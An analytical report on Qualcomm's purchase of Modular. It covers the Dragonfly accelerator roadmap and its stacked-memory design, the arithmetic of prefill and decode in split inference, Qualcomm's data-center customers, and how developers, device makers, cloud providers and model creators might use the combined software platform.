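The speed of the kernels for Qualcomm's accelerators is less certain, since those chips differ from Nvidia's GPUs much more than AMD's do. Mojo's early results on AMD's GPU ranged from full speed to less than 1% of it, and its early results on Qualcomm's chips will probably be similarly uneven.

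The promise of "optimal day-zero performance" on new Qualcomm chips is therefore ambitious. SemiAnalysis reported that one DeepSeek model ran 110 times faster on AMD's MI355X after 26 days of work on SGLang. The first version must have been very poor, even though AMD is an established GPU maker and SGLang already supported its chips. Qualcomm does have an advantage, because Modular's engineers can now work on a chip long before it goes on sale.

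When someone tests MAX on a Qualcomm accelerator, the efficiency score will depend on the baseline. An efficiency of 100% on an Nvidia GPU means matching code that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. Qualcomm's software is probably easier to match, so MAX could score 100% against it while leaving much of the chip idle. A better test would compare MAX's tokens per joule on the Qualcomm chip with those of a GPU running its best software.

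Portable software can fall short of a chip's full potential and still be worth using if the chip is efficient enough. Qualcomm estimates that its next accelerators will generate at least four times as many tokens per watt as GPUs. If that held and MAX reached 60% of the chips' potential, they would still be at least 2.4 times as efficient as GPUs. But if the hardware's real advantage were only 1.5 times, the same software would make the chips 0.9 times as efficient as GPUs, and customers would do better to keep their GPUs.

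## What does Modular add to Qualcomm's data-center chips?

Modular mainly adds software for the AI accelerators that Qualcomm plans to sell to many customers. Those customers will want to run new models quickly, often alongside other companies' chips. Modular probably adds little to the custom chips for two hyperscalers, and those chips make up the largest part of the data-center revenue Qualcomm expects in fiscal 2027. Modular has no stated role in Qualcomm's agreements with HUMAIN, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon.

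### The Dragonfly roadmap

Dragonfly is Qualcomm's brand for data-center products. Most of the dates below come from the roadmap Qualcomm (2026) published on June 24. The AI200 date comes from Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap At Investor Day 2026* (2026).

| Product | What it is | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI200 | Accelerator with LPDDR, the low-power memory that phones use | First deployments in the second half of 2026 |
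| AI250 | First accelerator with High Bandwidth Compute (HBC) | Samples in mid-2027 |
| AI300 | Accelerator with the second generation of HBC | Samples in 2028 |
| C1000 | Server CPU with more than 250 cores | On sale in 2028 |
| Custom silicon | Chips for two hyperscalers | Revenue from the last quarter of 2026 |

HBC, the most unusual part of the roadmap, puts a processor directly under each stack of memory chips, so data only has to move up and down. Most AI GPUs in data centers instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with the memory stacks beside the processor. Data travels sideways between the two through thousands of tiny wires, which uses power and produces heat.

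Qualcomm expects the AI250 to have an effective memory bandwidth of 133 terabytes per second per card, 18 times that of the AI200 (about 7.4 terabytes per second). The AI300 should reach 54 times the AI200's bandwidth, or about 400 terabytes per second. Qualcomm has not yet shown these bandwidths on a working chip, and Counterpoint warned that it still has to manufacture the stacks "at extreme scale".

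HBC also makes the software harder to write. A device can contain several stacks, and each processor presumably reads its own stack much faster than it reads the others. The compiler and kernels therefore have to put each block of weights in the stack above the processor that will use it.

### Which chip comes first, and when?

The AI250 will be the first accelerator with HBC, although Qualcomm's June roadmap introduced HBC and the AI300 together as new products. Qualcomm had described a "near-memory" design for the AI250 in October 2025, before it used the name HBC in public. It promised more than 10 times the effective bandwidth then, and has since raised the figure to 18 times.

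Pialis called the accelerator due in 2027 Qualcomm's third generation, but the roadmap lists the AI300 as the third. The roadmap starts with the AI200, and Pialis was probably also counting the AI 100 from 2019.

Amon and Pialis both said that the first HBC product would launch in mid-2027, but the roadmap lists "commercial sampling" then, which means sending early units to customers for testing. Large orders usually come later. Palkhiwala expects accelerator revenue to begin growing in the second half of fiscal 2027, which runs from late March to late September. If the AI250 is only reaching testers in the middle of that period, much of the revenue will probably come from the AI200. That would also mean that the AI200's 2026 deployments are small, or that Qualcomm will record the revenue from them later.

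The dates for the C1000 are easier to reconcile. Pialis said it would launch in the middle of 2028. In its slides, Qualcomm (2026) scheduled it for the second half of fiscal 2028, which ends that September. In its agreement with Meta, Qualcomm (2026) promised production from the second half of calendar 2028. All three dates fit if production starts between July and September 2028.

### Splitting inference across chips

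Qualcomm designed the AI300 for disaggregated inference, which means running different stages of the same request on different chips. The stages need different hardware. For example, suppose a user sends a 10,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. This model has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each.

Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the prompt. All 10,000 tokens are already available, so the model can process them together, fetching each weight once and using it 10,000 times. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, for a total of about 160 trillion operations across all the weights.

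During prefill, the model also fills the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that saves it from rereading the prompt for every new token. For each token, the cache holds two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, in each of the model's 32 layers:

2 sets × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

131,072 bytes × 10,000 tokens ≈ 1.3 GB

In the final stage, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must reread all the weights and the cache, about 17 GB in total, but does only about 16 billion operations with them.

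| | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each pass | 10,000 | 1 |
| Operations | 160 trillion | 16 billion |
| Data to read | 16 GB | 17 GB |
| Operations per byte | About 10,000 | About 1 |
| Main limit on speed | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |

At 7.4 terabytes per second, the AI200 could read those 17 GB about 430 times a second, which limits it to about 430 tokens a second for one user. The same calculation gives about 7,700 for the AI250. Real speeds will be lower, and serving many users together changes the balance because they share each reading of the weights. But extra bandwidth helps decode much more than prefill. That difference led Modular's engineers to write separate kernels for decode and prefill on Qualcomm's older card.

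A company could therefore run prefill on chips with a lot of arithmetic power and decode on chips with fast memory, but it would have to move the cache between them. Moving 1.3 GB takes 13 milliseconds over an 800-gigabit link, which carries 100 GB per second, and about 105 milliseconds over a 100-gigabit link. Thousands of requests may be competing for the same links.

### Why this needs software

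For every prompt, software has to pick a prefill chip with spare capacity, find a decode chip with enough free memory for the cache, start the transfer and send the answer back to the right user. If a chip fails halfway through, the software has to restart the request on another chip.

It also has to keep the right number of chips on each stage. Suppose that a prefill chip reads 50,000 tokens a second and a decode chip writes 5,000 for all its users combined. These speeds are only illustrative. At 100 requests a second, two kinds of work need very different mixtures:

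| Work | Prompt | Answer | Prefill chips | Decode chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 10,000 tokens | 200 tokens | 20 | 4 |
| Writing code | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 2 | 40 |

A data center with 20 prefill chips and 4 decode chips would handle the summaries well, but it could handle only a tenth of the coding requests. Good scheduling software can send other work to the idle chips or switch some of them to the busier stage. Switching helps much less if a chip does only one of the two stages well.

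AI agents make it more valuable to choose the right machine for each model call. If an agent calls a model 50 times with the same 10,000 tokens of background, then without caching the model processes 500,000 tokens of background. Software can reduce that to 10,000 by sending each call after the first to a machine that still has the background cached.

Chips from different makers may also store the cache in different number formats or arrange it differently in memory, so one chip may be unable to use what another has written. A single platform that compiles the model for both chips can make the formats match. Davis told Qualcomm's investors that Modular would turn mixed systems into "multi-silicon AI token factories", in which customers use the best chip for each job.

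Modular still has to show how well this works with Qualcomm's hardware. Modular Cloud can already run one copy of a model on Nvidia's GPUs and another on AMD's, but that is easier because the copies don't exchange caches. Qualcomm's card handled both stages itself in the integration work that the two companies described in August.

Disaggregation also affects how to read Qualcomm's claim of "4–8x" better performance per watt. According to a footnote, Qualcomm estimated this from memory bandwidth per watt per card, so the figure is about decode. If decode uses 60% of the energy for a request and a new chip makes it four times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55:

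40 for prefill + 60 ÷ 4 for decode = 55

The whole request then becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. An eightfold improvement in decode would raise that only to 2.1 times. Customers would gain more the longer their answers are relative to their prompts. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, noted that many of Qualcomm's headline figures were internal estimates and urged the company to submit its accelerators to independent tests such as MLPerf Inference.

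### The software Qualcomm already had

The Next Web (2026) wrote that Modular could give Qualcomm an easy route for developers that it "currently lacks". That fairly describes Qualcomm's standing with developers, but Qualcomm already had software for its accelerators. Eight months before the deal, it was advertising support for the main AI frameworks, disaggregated serving and "one-click" deployment of models from Hugging Face.

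Qualcomm's investor day slides show that it had its own compiler, a library for passing data between chips, a tool for finding slow code, and a library that adapts language models to its accelerators. The Qualcomm AI Inference Suite, which serves models, sat above these. The slides also list SGLang and llm-d, an open-source program for spreading inference across many machines. Qualcomm called all this "a complete software stack for AI inference" a few slides before it introduced Modular.

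Amon gave a more modest answer when Buchalter asked about software maturity. He pointed to lessons from the AI 100, support for Triton and ExecuTorch, and new models running within 24 hours. He didn't say whether he meant the Triton language or the Triton Inference Server, Nvidia's program for serving models. The slides list the server, and supporting it takes much less work than compiling kernels written in the Triton language.

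The 24-hour figure is impressive if it applies to most new models, but models that resemble earlier ones are easier to add than those with a new way of selecting tokens, such as MiniMax's M3. Amon also said only that the models would be running. A model can produce correct answers on the first day and still need weeks of tuning to become fast.

### What Modular is meant to add

With Modular, customers can use the same model code and serving software on Qualcomm's accelerators and on the GPUs they already own, while Qualcomm's own software served Qualcomm's chips. Davis's slide matched each Modular product with Nvidia software: Mojo with CUDA, MAX with Triton and TensorRT-LLM, and Modular Cloud with Dynamo. ABI Research noted that most of Modular's competitors in inference, such as Fireworks AI and Baseten, concentrate on GPUs.

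The acquisition also adds experience in running models for customers. In February 2026, Modular had bought BentoML, which makes software for deploying models. A chipmaker whose engineers run a busy service will quickly learn which kernels are slow and which failures matter. Qualcomm previously had to learn much of this from its customers.

For now, Qualcomm has more software to maintain. MAX still depends on Qualcomm's lower-level code to start kernels and pass data between chips, and existing customers may want to keep using Qualcomm's own compiler. Lattner once criticized Qualcomm and other companies for having too many codebases, and he will have to decide which overlapping parts to drop.

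Modular could make the biggest difference in the months before a new chip goes on sale. According to LSEG's transcript, Amon told analysts on July 29, when Qualcomm announced the closing, that the company had completed the "tape-out" of the first HBC design, meaning it had sent the finished design to the factory. It was too late for the employees who joined from Modular to change that chip, although Modular had already been working with Qualcomm and may have given some advice. The AI300 is probably the first accelerator whose hardware they can influence much.

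Modular's engineers have about a year between the closing and the AI250's first samples. They took less than six months to get Gemma 4 working on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, so a year should be enough to get several important models running. Making them fast will be harder, since HBC is new and the engineers have to do much of the early work without finished chips. They can use a simulator to test whether a kernel is correct, but it may be too slow to run a whole model.

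The promise of good performance on "day zero" therefore matters most when sampling begins, because many customers want to see working silicon before they decide. If slow kernels reduce the AI250's advantage in those tests, a customer may order something else before the software improves. Qualcomm also plans a new accelerator every year, so if kernels take six months to tune, each chip would run at its best for only six months before its successor arrives.

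According to Counterpoint, Qualcomm said that Modular's software already brings Dragonfly's inference performance level with CUDA's. That is hard to accept as a description of measured results, because two months later GPT-2 was the only model Modular had reported running on the AI200, and the AI250 chip wasn't finished.

### How much does each product depend on Modular?

Palkhiwala told investors what would make up the $5 billion Qualcomm is targeting for fiscal 2027, but he didn't give an amount for each product. The last column below is a judgment based on how customers would use each product.

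| Product | First revenue | Part of the fiscal 2027 target | Need for Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Fiscal 2026 | A smaller part | None |
| Custom silicon | October–December 2026 | By far the largest, at least $2 billion | Low |
| Accelerators | Second half of fiscal 2027 | A part, mostly late in the year | High |
| CPUs | Second half of fiscal 2028 | None | Low |

The $2 billion minimum for custom silicon comes from Palkhiwala's statement that each of the two hyperscalers would bring in more than $1 billion. That leaves at most $3 billion for accelerators and connectivity together, and probably much less.

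Modular can't have been the reason for the custom-chip orders. In April 2026, Qualcomm (2026) said that a custom-silicon project with a leading hyperscaler was on track, and by the investor day it had won a second. The customers also control much of the design. Some give Qualcomm a specification to design from, while others supply a finished layout and leave Qualcomm mostly to arrange manufacturing and testing. A hyperscaler that knows exactly what chip it wants usually has its own compiler team.

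One exception is the custom chips Pialis wants to sell to hyperscalers, which would contain Qualcomm's own processors and HBC. Modular's kernels for those parts could save the customer work. Pialis said hyperscalers and other customers had been calling all morning to ask how they could use Modular's technology. This suggests some interest, but he was promoting the purchase and named none of the callers.

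Accelerators need Modular much more. Qualcomm wants to sell the same chip to cloud companies, governments and businesses, which will run different models. Few of them can afford a team to write kernels for a new kind of hardware, and for many the savings might not cover the cost of switching. ABI Research also expects a neutral software layer to help hyperscalers install Qualcomm's racks beside their own chips. That is plausible, though the largest hyperscalers already have their own software for this.

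An AI platform matters less for the C1000, which will mainly run ordinary server programs, coordinate AI agents and feed data to accelerators. Developers can compile most of those programs with existing tools, and far more server software runs on Arm chips now than when Qualcomm launched Centriq. Modular would matter more for versions of the C1000 with HBC attached, which could run AI models themselves.

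So Qualcomm could reach most of its fiscal 2027 target even if the integration with Modular went badly. But Amon said in July that the growth from $5 billion to $15 billion over the following two years would come from accelerators and CPUs as well as further generations of custom chips. If custom chips supplied half of the extra $10 billion, accelerators and CPUs would have to supply the other $5 billion, and accelerators are more likely than CPUs to fall short without good software.

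### HUMAIN, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, was Qualcomm's first data-center customer, according to Pialis, and Palkhiwala expects it to account for a "significant portion" of fiscal 2027 revenue. Counterpoint reported that HUMAIN had committed to a 200-megawatt data center with Qualcomm's hardware. A rack of AI200 cards draws 160 kilowatts and has 43 terabytes of memory, which implies about 56 cards with 768 GB each. The full 200 megawatts could power 1,250 racks, or about 70,000 cards, but the real number would be lower because cooling and other equipment also need power.

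HUMAIN chose Qualcomm before Qualcomm agreed to buy Modular. According to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*, Amon was already saying in late 2025 that HUMAIN would probably bring data-center sales forward from fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2027. In his message to the investor day, HUMAIN's CEO, Tareq Amin, praised Qualcomm's approach to power consumption and didn't mention Modular. HUMAIN may still benefit from Modular later, because customers like Adobe will bring models that HUMAIN didn't choose. Qualcomm announced on August 31 that Adobe was moving AI workloads to HUMAIN's platform.

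Meta agreed to buy several generations of Qualcomm CPUs, starting with the C1000. Neither company gave Modular a role in the agreement. Meta created PyTorch and has plenty of engineers who can adapt its software to a new CPU, so it has little obvious need for Modular's help.

Microsoft's commitment is less clear. Pialis said that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, would explain how Microsoft would deploy HBC in its Azure data centers, and Counterpoint reported that Microsoft had confirmed the deployment. In the video, Nadella said that he was excited about HBC and looked forward to "building on that together", but he gave no date or quantity. Qualcomm's roadmap announcement from the same day describes an agreement with Meta and names more than 30 supporting companies, but Microsoft isn't among them. Nadella also spoke of bringing silicon and software together, but only about Microsoft's work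 with Qualcomm in general.

On September 8, Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of customized silicon for inference and on optical links for data centers. Qualcomm hasn't said whether Amazon is one of its two custom-silicon hyperscalers. The announcement doesn't mention Modular, although the purchase had closed six weeks earlier. Amazon already has its own AI chips and software for them. Modular announced support for Amazon's Trainium chips in August, but that helps people use Amazon's existing chips, not the new ones planned with Qualcomm.

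Qualcomm offered Amazon a financial incentive instead. According to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026), Amazon received a warrant to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each. Amazon earns the right to use it in stages as it meets terms such as buying Qualcomm's server chips. The shares would equal about 2.3% of those outstanding in November, and Amazon would pay about $4 billion for all of them. The warrant works like a rebate that grows with Qualcomm's share price. At $200 a share, for example, it would be worth:

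25 million × ($200 − $161.26) ≈ $970 million

AMD gave OpenAI a larger incentive of the same kind. Customers this large may care more about sharing in the supplier's success than about portable software.

Counterpoint also reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, would buy Dragonfly chips and produce its own chip with Qualcomm's help. When an analyst asked in July about US restrictions on sales to China, Amon named no customers but said the restrictions didn't affect Qualcomm's current projects. ByteDance has many AI engineers, so it too could probably manage without Modular for its own chip.

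### Integration since the purchase

Qualcomm and Modular have published more evidence of technical progress than of sales. In the main release, an August article, Reyes and colleagues reported that Gemma 4 ran on the older Cloud AI 100 Ultra, but that the AI200 had got only as far as running GPT-2.

Once Modular publishes its code for Dragonfly, as it has promised, customers and outside engineers can fix problems themselves instead of waiting for Qualcomm. The code should also show how much of its work on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra Modular could reuse for the AI200, which would be a good indication of how quickly it can support the AI250.

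ABI Research recommended that Qualcomm install its own accelerators in Modular Cloud and charge developers by the token to run open models on them. Developers could then try an AI200 without buying one, and firms such as Artificial Analysis could compare its speed and price with those of other services. Qualcomm would also have a use for its first racks while larger customers were still deciding.

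## Why would developers, device makers, cloud providers and model creators use the combined platform?

All four groups could save work with the combined platform, but only some have shown much interest. MiniMax, a large model creator, is a Modular customer, and developers already use Modular's software on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Device makers buy Qualcomm's chips in large numbers, but Qualcomm only began extending Modular's software to those chips in September 2026. Cloud providers have agreed to buy Qualcomm's hardware but haven't named Modular as a reason.

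### Developers

A developer who wants the same AI feature on a website, a Windows laptop and an Android phone may have to prepare the model three times with different tools. Any of these tools may lack an operation the model needs, and the three versions may give slightly different answers, so the developer has to test each one.

The combined platform is meant to let developers describe a model once in MAX and run it anywhere. At its August conference, Modular presented a plan for developers to start on a machine at their desk, such as a Mac Mini or a Snapdragon computer, then move to data-center chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon or Qualcomm (ServeTheHome, 2026). This suits the many people who try an idea on their own computer before paying for a server.

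Mojo is an obstacle for some developers. ABI Research's *Qualcomm Announces Modular Acquisition* points out that the AI market runs almost entirely on Python, although Mojo works with Python code and MAX has a Python interface. Most developers would only call models through MAX and never write Mojo. Kernel developers would have to learn it, and Modular needs them to extend the platform.

There is some sign that developers want Mojo on Qualcomm's devices. In the Modular forum thread *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, one developer was excited by the idea of Mojo on Snapdragon phones and laptops. But the same developer doubted Qualcomm's commitment to open source and called Linux support on its PC chips "still immature".

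Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm Opens Mojo to Challenge CUDA* argues that Qualcomm loses nothing by giving Mojo away, because it would never have earned much from compiler licenses and any developer who leaves CUDA becomes a possible customer for its chips. The point about licenses is right, but Qualcomm paid billions of dollars for Modular, which makes Mojo.

### Hugging Face

On the day it announced the Modular deal, Qualcomm (2026) announced a broader partnership with Hugging Face, whose website has 16 million developers and more than 3 million open models. An AI agent would take a model from the site, set it up, optimize it and deploy it with "zero manual integration work" on a Qualcomm chip, which could be in a phone, car, factory machine or data center. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, said the companies would use Modular's software and tools for this.

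Hugging Face also plans to run some of its own storage and inference services on Dragonfly hardware, which would make it a data-center customer. Qualcomm's customers would get access to Hugging Face's paid subscription. The two companies want to let agents divide work between devices and the cloud.

Nearly all of this was planned but had no date. The 16 million developers are Hugging Face's users, and few of them have chosen Qualcomm. If 1% tried a Qualcomm chip, that would be 160,000 people, a very good result for a newcomer. But Hugging Face works with other chipmakers too, and Google has already tested TorchTPU on thousands of the site's models.

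The agent will probably do well with models that resemble ones MAX already supports. When a model needs a kernel that nobody has written, the agent would have to write it, check that it gives correct answers and make it reasonably fast. Modular's engineers already use agents for parts of this work, but they can spot a bad result, while most Hugging Face users would have to trust the agent.

### Arduino, Edge Impulse and Foundries.io

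Qualcomm had bought three other companies to attract developers, mainly those who build industrial products and robots. Nakul Duggal, who runs its car, industrial and robotics businesses, described them in Qualcomm's investor day transcript:

| Company | What it brought to Qualcomm |
|---|---|
| Arduino | Inexpensive circuit boards for building prototypes, and 33 million developers |
| Edge Impulse | Tools for training and tuning small models that run on devices |
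| Foundries.io | Software for maintaining Linux on industrial devices |

Duggal said Qualcomm had made these purchases in the previous 18 months, and he counted Modular as the fourth. Qualcomm bought Foundries.io in 2024, however, somewhat before that period.

Together, the three companies help a small manufacturer turn an idea into a product. An engineer can build a prototype on an Arduino board with one of Qualcomm's Dragonwing industrial chips, train a model with Edge Impulse, and order modules with a similar chip for the finished machine. Foundries.io's software keeps the machine's Linux system up to date after the sale. Modular could add larger models and faster kernels to these tools.

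Most of Arduino's 33 million developers have little use for Modular today. The classic Arduino Uno has 2 KB of working memory, enough for about a thousand model weights at 2 bytes each. Newer boards such as the UNO Q and VENTUNO Q are much better candidates for Modular's software. The UNO Q, launched in October 2025, was Arduino's first board with a Dragonwing chip. Duggal said the more powerful VENTUNO Q would follow in August 2026 and could perform 40 trillion operations a second.

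### Why AI agents could move work to devices

Qualcomm's argument for running AI on both devices and servers starts with how many tokens agents use. An ordinary chatbot turn takes about 10,000 tokens, while an agent working on its own may need a million for one task, according to Asia Electronics Industry's *Qualcomm Ignites Global AI Agent Hardware Revolution* (2026), a report on Amon's June speech at the Computex trade show in Taiwan. Amon cited an estimate that worldwide use will grow fortyfold, from 31.7 billion tokens every ten seconds in 2026 to 1.27 trillion every ten seconds by 2030.

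A company that sells chips for phones and data centers stands to gain from such a forecast. Processing forty times as many tokens also won't cost forty times as much, because each token is getting cheaper. But even if token use grew much more slowly, AI companies would still want to save cloud capacity.

Amon told investors that major AI companies wanted to move work to devices because they had "a better use for some of my tokens in the cloud". When a model runs on a phone, the phone's owner has already paid for the chip and pays for the electricity. In *Qualcomm's Investor Day 2026*, Blanchard and Burke (2026) also expected cloud prices to push users toward cheaper options. Running a model locally can also keep data private and avoid the delay of sending it to a server. Amon said both device and cloud use would grow, and he didn't expect devices to replace the cloud.

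### Qualcomm's demonstrations

A program called an orchestrator divides a task into steps. It sends the easier steps to a small model on a device and the harder ones to larger models in the cloud. Amon showed this at Computex and again at the investor day.

| Demonstration | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Coding task, Computex | 1.4 million tokens and 60% of the cost |
| Making a webpage, Computex | 30% of the cloud tokens and three-quarters of the cost |
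| Research and a webpage, investor day | 10% to 50%, depending on the prompt |

At the investor day, one computer used only Claude Opus 4.6, an expensive cloud model, while the other divided the work among several local and cloud models. Amon said the results would be the same. He didn't say whether the 10% to 50% referred to tokens or money.

The webpage figures from Computex, which also appear in ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Computex 2026 Live Coverage* (2026), show that moving work to the device may not have been the main source of the saving. If the cloud tokens had kept the same average price, using 30% fewer would have cut the cost by 30%. Instead it fell by 75%:

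Average price of the remaining cloud tokens: 0.25 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 36% of the original

The orchestrator probably sent many steps to cheaper cloud models. Or the device may have generated the most expensive tokens, since companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. A customer can switch to a cheaper cloud model without buying a Qualcomm chip, so the demonstration is better evidence for choosing models carefully than for running them on devices.

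Qualcomm also chose the tasks and reported the results itself. Two webpages are easy to compare by eye, but two versions of a program may look equally good until one fails. The reported savings don't account for the electricity the device uses.

Amon didn't mention Modular when he described the investor day demonstration, and an orchestrator doesn't need Modular's software. It can send requests in the same format to two models run by different programs. A common layer is more useful when a company wants to run the same model on a device and in the cloud, for example by using a laptop when it is plugged in and the cloud when its battery is low. The company could then adapt the model once and expect similar answers in both places.

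### Why devices are harder than data centers

Memory limits which models a device can run. Even at 4 bits per weight, the version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights takes about 16 GB. Many phones have 8 to 16 GB in total, and the operating system and other apps need part of it. A model with 4 billion weights takes 2 GB at 4 bits, so it fits, but it is less capable. Cars have more memory, and Duggal said that Qualcomm's dashboard computers already run models with 30 billion weights.

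Speed is a problem even when the model fits. If a phone reads 80 GB of memory per second, it can go through those 2 GB of weights at most 40 times a second, which limits it to about 40 tokens a second for one user. If the model has to write 100,000 of the tokens in an agent's million-token task, writing them all on the phone would take about 42 minutes at best. Phones can take over some of an agent's steps, but few people would wait that long for the whole task.

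The battery sets another limit. A typical large phone battery holds about 19 watt-hours, so an agent that drew 2 watts continuously would empty it in less than ten hours, even with the screen off. According to Creative Strategies' *Qualcomm at Computex*, the CPU, NPU, GPU and wireless connection must share the same power budget.

App developers also can't choose the chip. Their apps have to run on whatever phones users own, including old ones and those with a competitor's processor, whereas a data center may have thousands of identical accelerators. Qualcomm alone sends more than 75 finished chip designs to factories each year, though many of these aren't processors that run AI models. GSMA Intelligence's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026* (2026) describes the industrial market as very fragmented in both technologies and companies. Mojo's parameters make it easier to tune a kernel for many chips,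 but somebody still has to test it on them.

Other companies control the main operating systems. Google decides how Android works and builds its Gemini models into it. Microsoft does the same with Windows and its own AI features, and Modular needs Microsoft's help to make Mojo run directly on Windows. Even HUMAIN, a Qualcomm data-center customer, will start with Windows on its new Snapdragon PC and introduce its own operating system in 2027, according to Qualcomm (2026).

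Linux would give Qualcomm and Modular more control. Qualcomm's *Announcing Linux on Snapdragon X2 Series Early Developer Preview* (2026) covers drivers for the NPU and GPU in its latest PC chips. 안 (2026) reported in *사흘간 숨가빴던 퀄컴 AI 축제⋯스마트폰 넘어 '퍼스널 AI' 확장*, on the Korean news site iNews24, that Qualcomm planned to support Debian, a widely used version of Linux, by the end of the year and to seek certification for another, Ubuntu, in the first half of 2027. This will help developers, but far fewer people buy Linux laptops than Windows ones.

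### Does Modular replace Qualcomm's device tools?

For now, Modular joins Qualcomm's existing tools. The main one is Qualcomm AI Hub, a website with models that Qualcomm has already optimized for its chips. The site had more than 100 models when it expanded to PCs, according to TeleInfoToday's *Qualcomm AI Hub Expands to On-Device AI Apps for Snapdragon-Powered PCs*. Developers can also upload a PyTorch or TensorFlow model and have AI Hub compile it for a particular Qualcomm chip. Other developers use ExecuTorch.

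Lattner presented plans for Snapdragon at a Qualcomm event in Hawaii in September. In another iNews24 article, *퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대*, 안 (2026) reported that Qualcomm had started extending Modular's software from data-center accelerators to Snapdragon PCs and other devices, but gave no completion date.

Some of the work on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra should carry over to Snapdragon NPUs, because both use Hexagon designs. But the two have different amounts of memory and different drivers, and a phone can't use a kernel designed for exclusive use of a server.

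Results on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra also give some idea of whether MAX could eventually replace Qualcomm's older software. Reyes and colleagues wrote that Gemma 4 performed "on par" with the existing software for the card, but gave no figures. For the much smaller GPT-2, their first version was about 1.6 times slower than a PyTorch version for the same card. After three weeks of tuning, it was 6.7 times as fast as the PyTorch version.

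If MAX matches the old software on Snapdragon too, Qualcomm could save money by maintaining only one of them. A developer whose app already works well through AI Hub would have little reason to move, unless the app also had to run on other companies' chips.

### Device makers

Device makers pay for NPUs that many apps never use. One reason, according to TWIML's *Snapdragon Summit 2025* (2025), is that more software runs in a browser and relies on servers, so its developers have less need for the chip in the user's laptop. If Modular made it easier to write apps for NPUs, device makers could give buyers a better reason to replace an old phone or PC. A company that uses chips from both Qualcomm and a competitor could also offer the same AI features on all its products.

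Device makers want AI features. Amon said companies were working on 40 designs for new kinds of personal device that use Qualcomm's chips. In June, the startup AGI, Inc. announced that it would adapt its agents to Snapdragon. TelecomDrive's *Qualcomm, AGI partner to enable on-device AI to Snapdragon devices* (2026) says manufacturers could build these agents into their devices. The same month, Qualcomm and six suppliers of car software and electronics announced a plan for AI assistants in vehicles. They are using Qualcomm's own Agent AI Runtime, according to Gasgoo's *Qualcomm Announces On-Device AI Claw Ecosystem Plan* (2026).

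These projects show demand for AI on devices, but none of the announcements depends on Modular. Device makers may not care much which compiler their app developers use, as long as the apps are available and don't drain the battery. They might welcome portable software mainly because it would let them threaten to switch to another chipmaker, which would not be good for Qualcomm.

### Cloud providers

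Cloud providers often can't get enough accelerators, and those that buy from several makers have to maintain separate software for each. With Modular, a provider could in theory add Qualcomm's accelerators to a data center full of GPUs and send each job to whichever chip runs it most cheaply. Smaller providers have the most to gain, because hyperscalers can afford their own compiler teams.

There is little public evidence that cloud providers want a combined platform from Qualcomm. In August, Modular announced that it was working on an alliance in which cloud companies, data-center operators, chipmakers and model providers would help shape the platform, but it named no members. Smaller cloud providers may hesitate because Modular Cloud competes with many of them in selling tokens from open models.

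Modular Cloud has shown that the software can handle real customers. For several months before its public launch, it ran under the name ModelRun and served requests from OpenRouter, a website that passes developers' requests to competing model providers. Modular says the service ranked at or near the top for speed. At the time, Modular had not yet brought any Qualcomm accelerators into production, so these results are weak evidence of how well a provider would do with them.

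### Model creators

A company that releases a new model wants people to be able to run it immediately. If the model has an unusual design, engineers have to write new kernels for each kind of chip, and users may choose a competitor's model before the kernels are ready. A common platform would let the model's creator do more of that work once, and make the model available on phones and in cars as well as on servers.

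MiniMax is the best evidence that model creators want Modular's help, because it trusts Modular with the production traffic for its M3 model, even though M3 needed special kernels. But MiniMax needed fast service on existing hardware, and when Modular announced the arrangement, it was running production work only on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. MiniMax's choice is therefore stronger evidence that Modular's engineers are good than that model creators will come to Qualcomm's chips.

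Creators of open models have the most to gain from putting them on devices. Anyone can already download the weights, so supporting more chips brings more users without exposing anything secret. Companies that keep their weights secret risk someone extracting a model from a phone and copying it, so they may prefer to put a small model on the device and keep their best one in the cloud.

Amon said every company that makes large AI models now talks to Qualcomm, and that in China the model companies building agents have become customers alongside the phone makers. Qualcomm's chips are in so many phones that these companies have good reasons to talk to it whether or not they want to use Modular.

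### Could Modular become another Android or Linux?

Amon's comparison with Android and Linux holds only if all four groups join. Developers want a platform with many devices and models, while device makers and model creators want one with many developers. Android and Linux both overcame this problem, but Modular only partly shares the conditions that helped them.

| Condition | Android | Linux | Modular in late 2026 |
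|---|---|---|---|
| License | Free, with an open-source core | Free and open source | Mojo is open source; MAX has its own license |
| Why companies joined | Phone makers needed an answer to the iPhone | Server companies wanted a cheaper alternative to Unix and Windows | Many companies want an alternative to CUDA |
| Who controls it | Google, which earned its money from advertising | A community led by Linus Torvalds | Qualcomm, which sells chips |
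| Existing software | Developers wrote new apps | Much Unix software needed few changes | Many models work, but CUDA kernels need rewriting |

Modular best meets the condition of a shared need. When Google announced Android in 2007, 34 companies joined its alliance, including Qualcomm. Most phone makers couldn't build an operating system as good as Apple's on their own, and Google's was free. Many chipmakers today similarly can't match Nvidia's CUDA on their own. ServeTheHome thought it significant that AMD appeared on stage at Modular's conference, since AMD competes with both Nvidia and Qualcomm.

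But phone makers in 2007 had few good alternatives to Android, while AI developers already have PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, which are free and work on chips from several makers. Being open therefore won't be enough for Modular, which also has to be noticeably faster or easier to use. Qualcomm's control of the platform also differs from Google's control of Android, because Google made money whichever Android phone people bought, while Qualcomm earns most of its money when people buy devices with its own chips.

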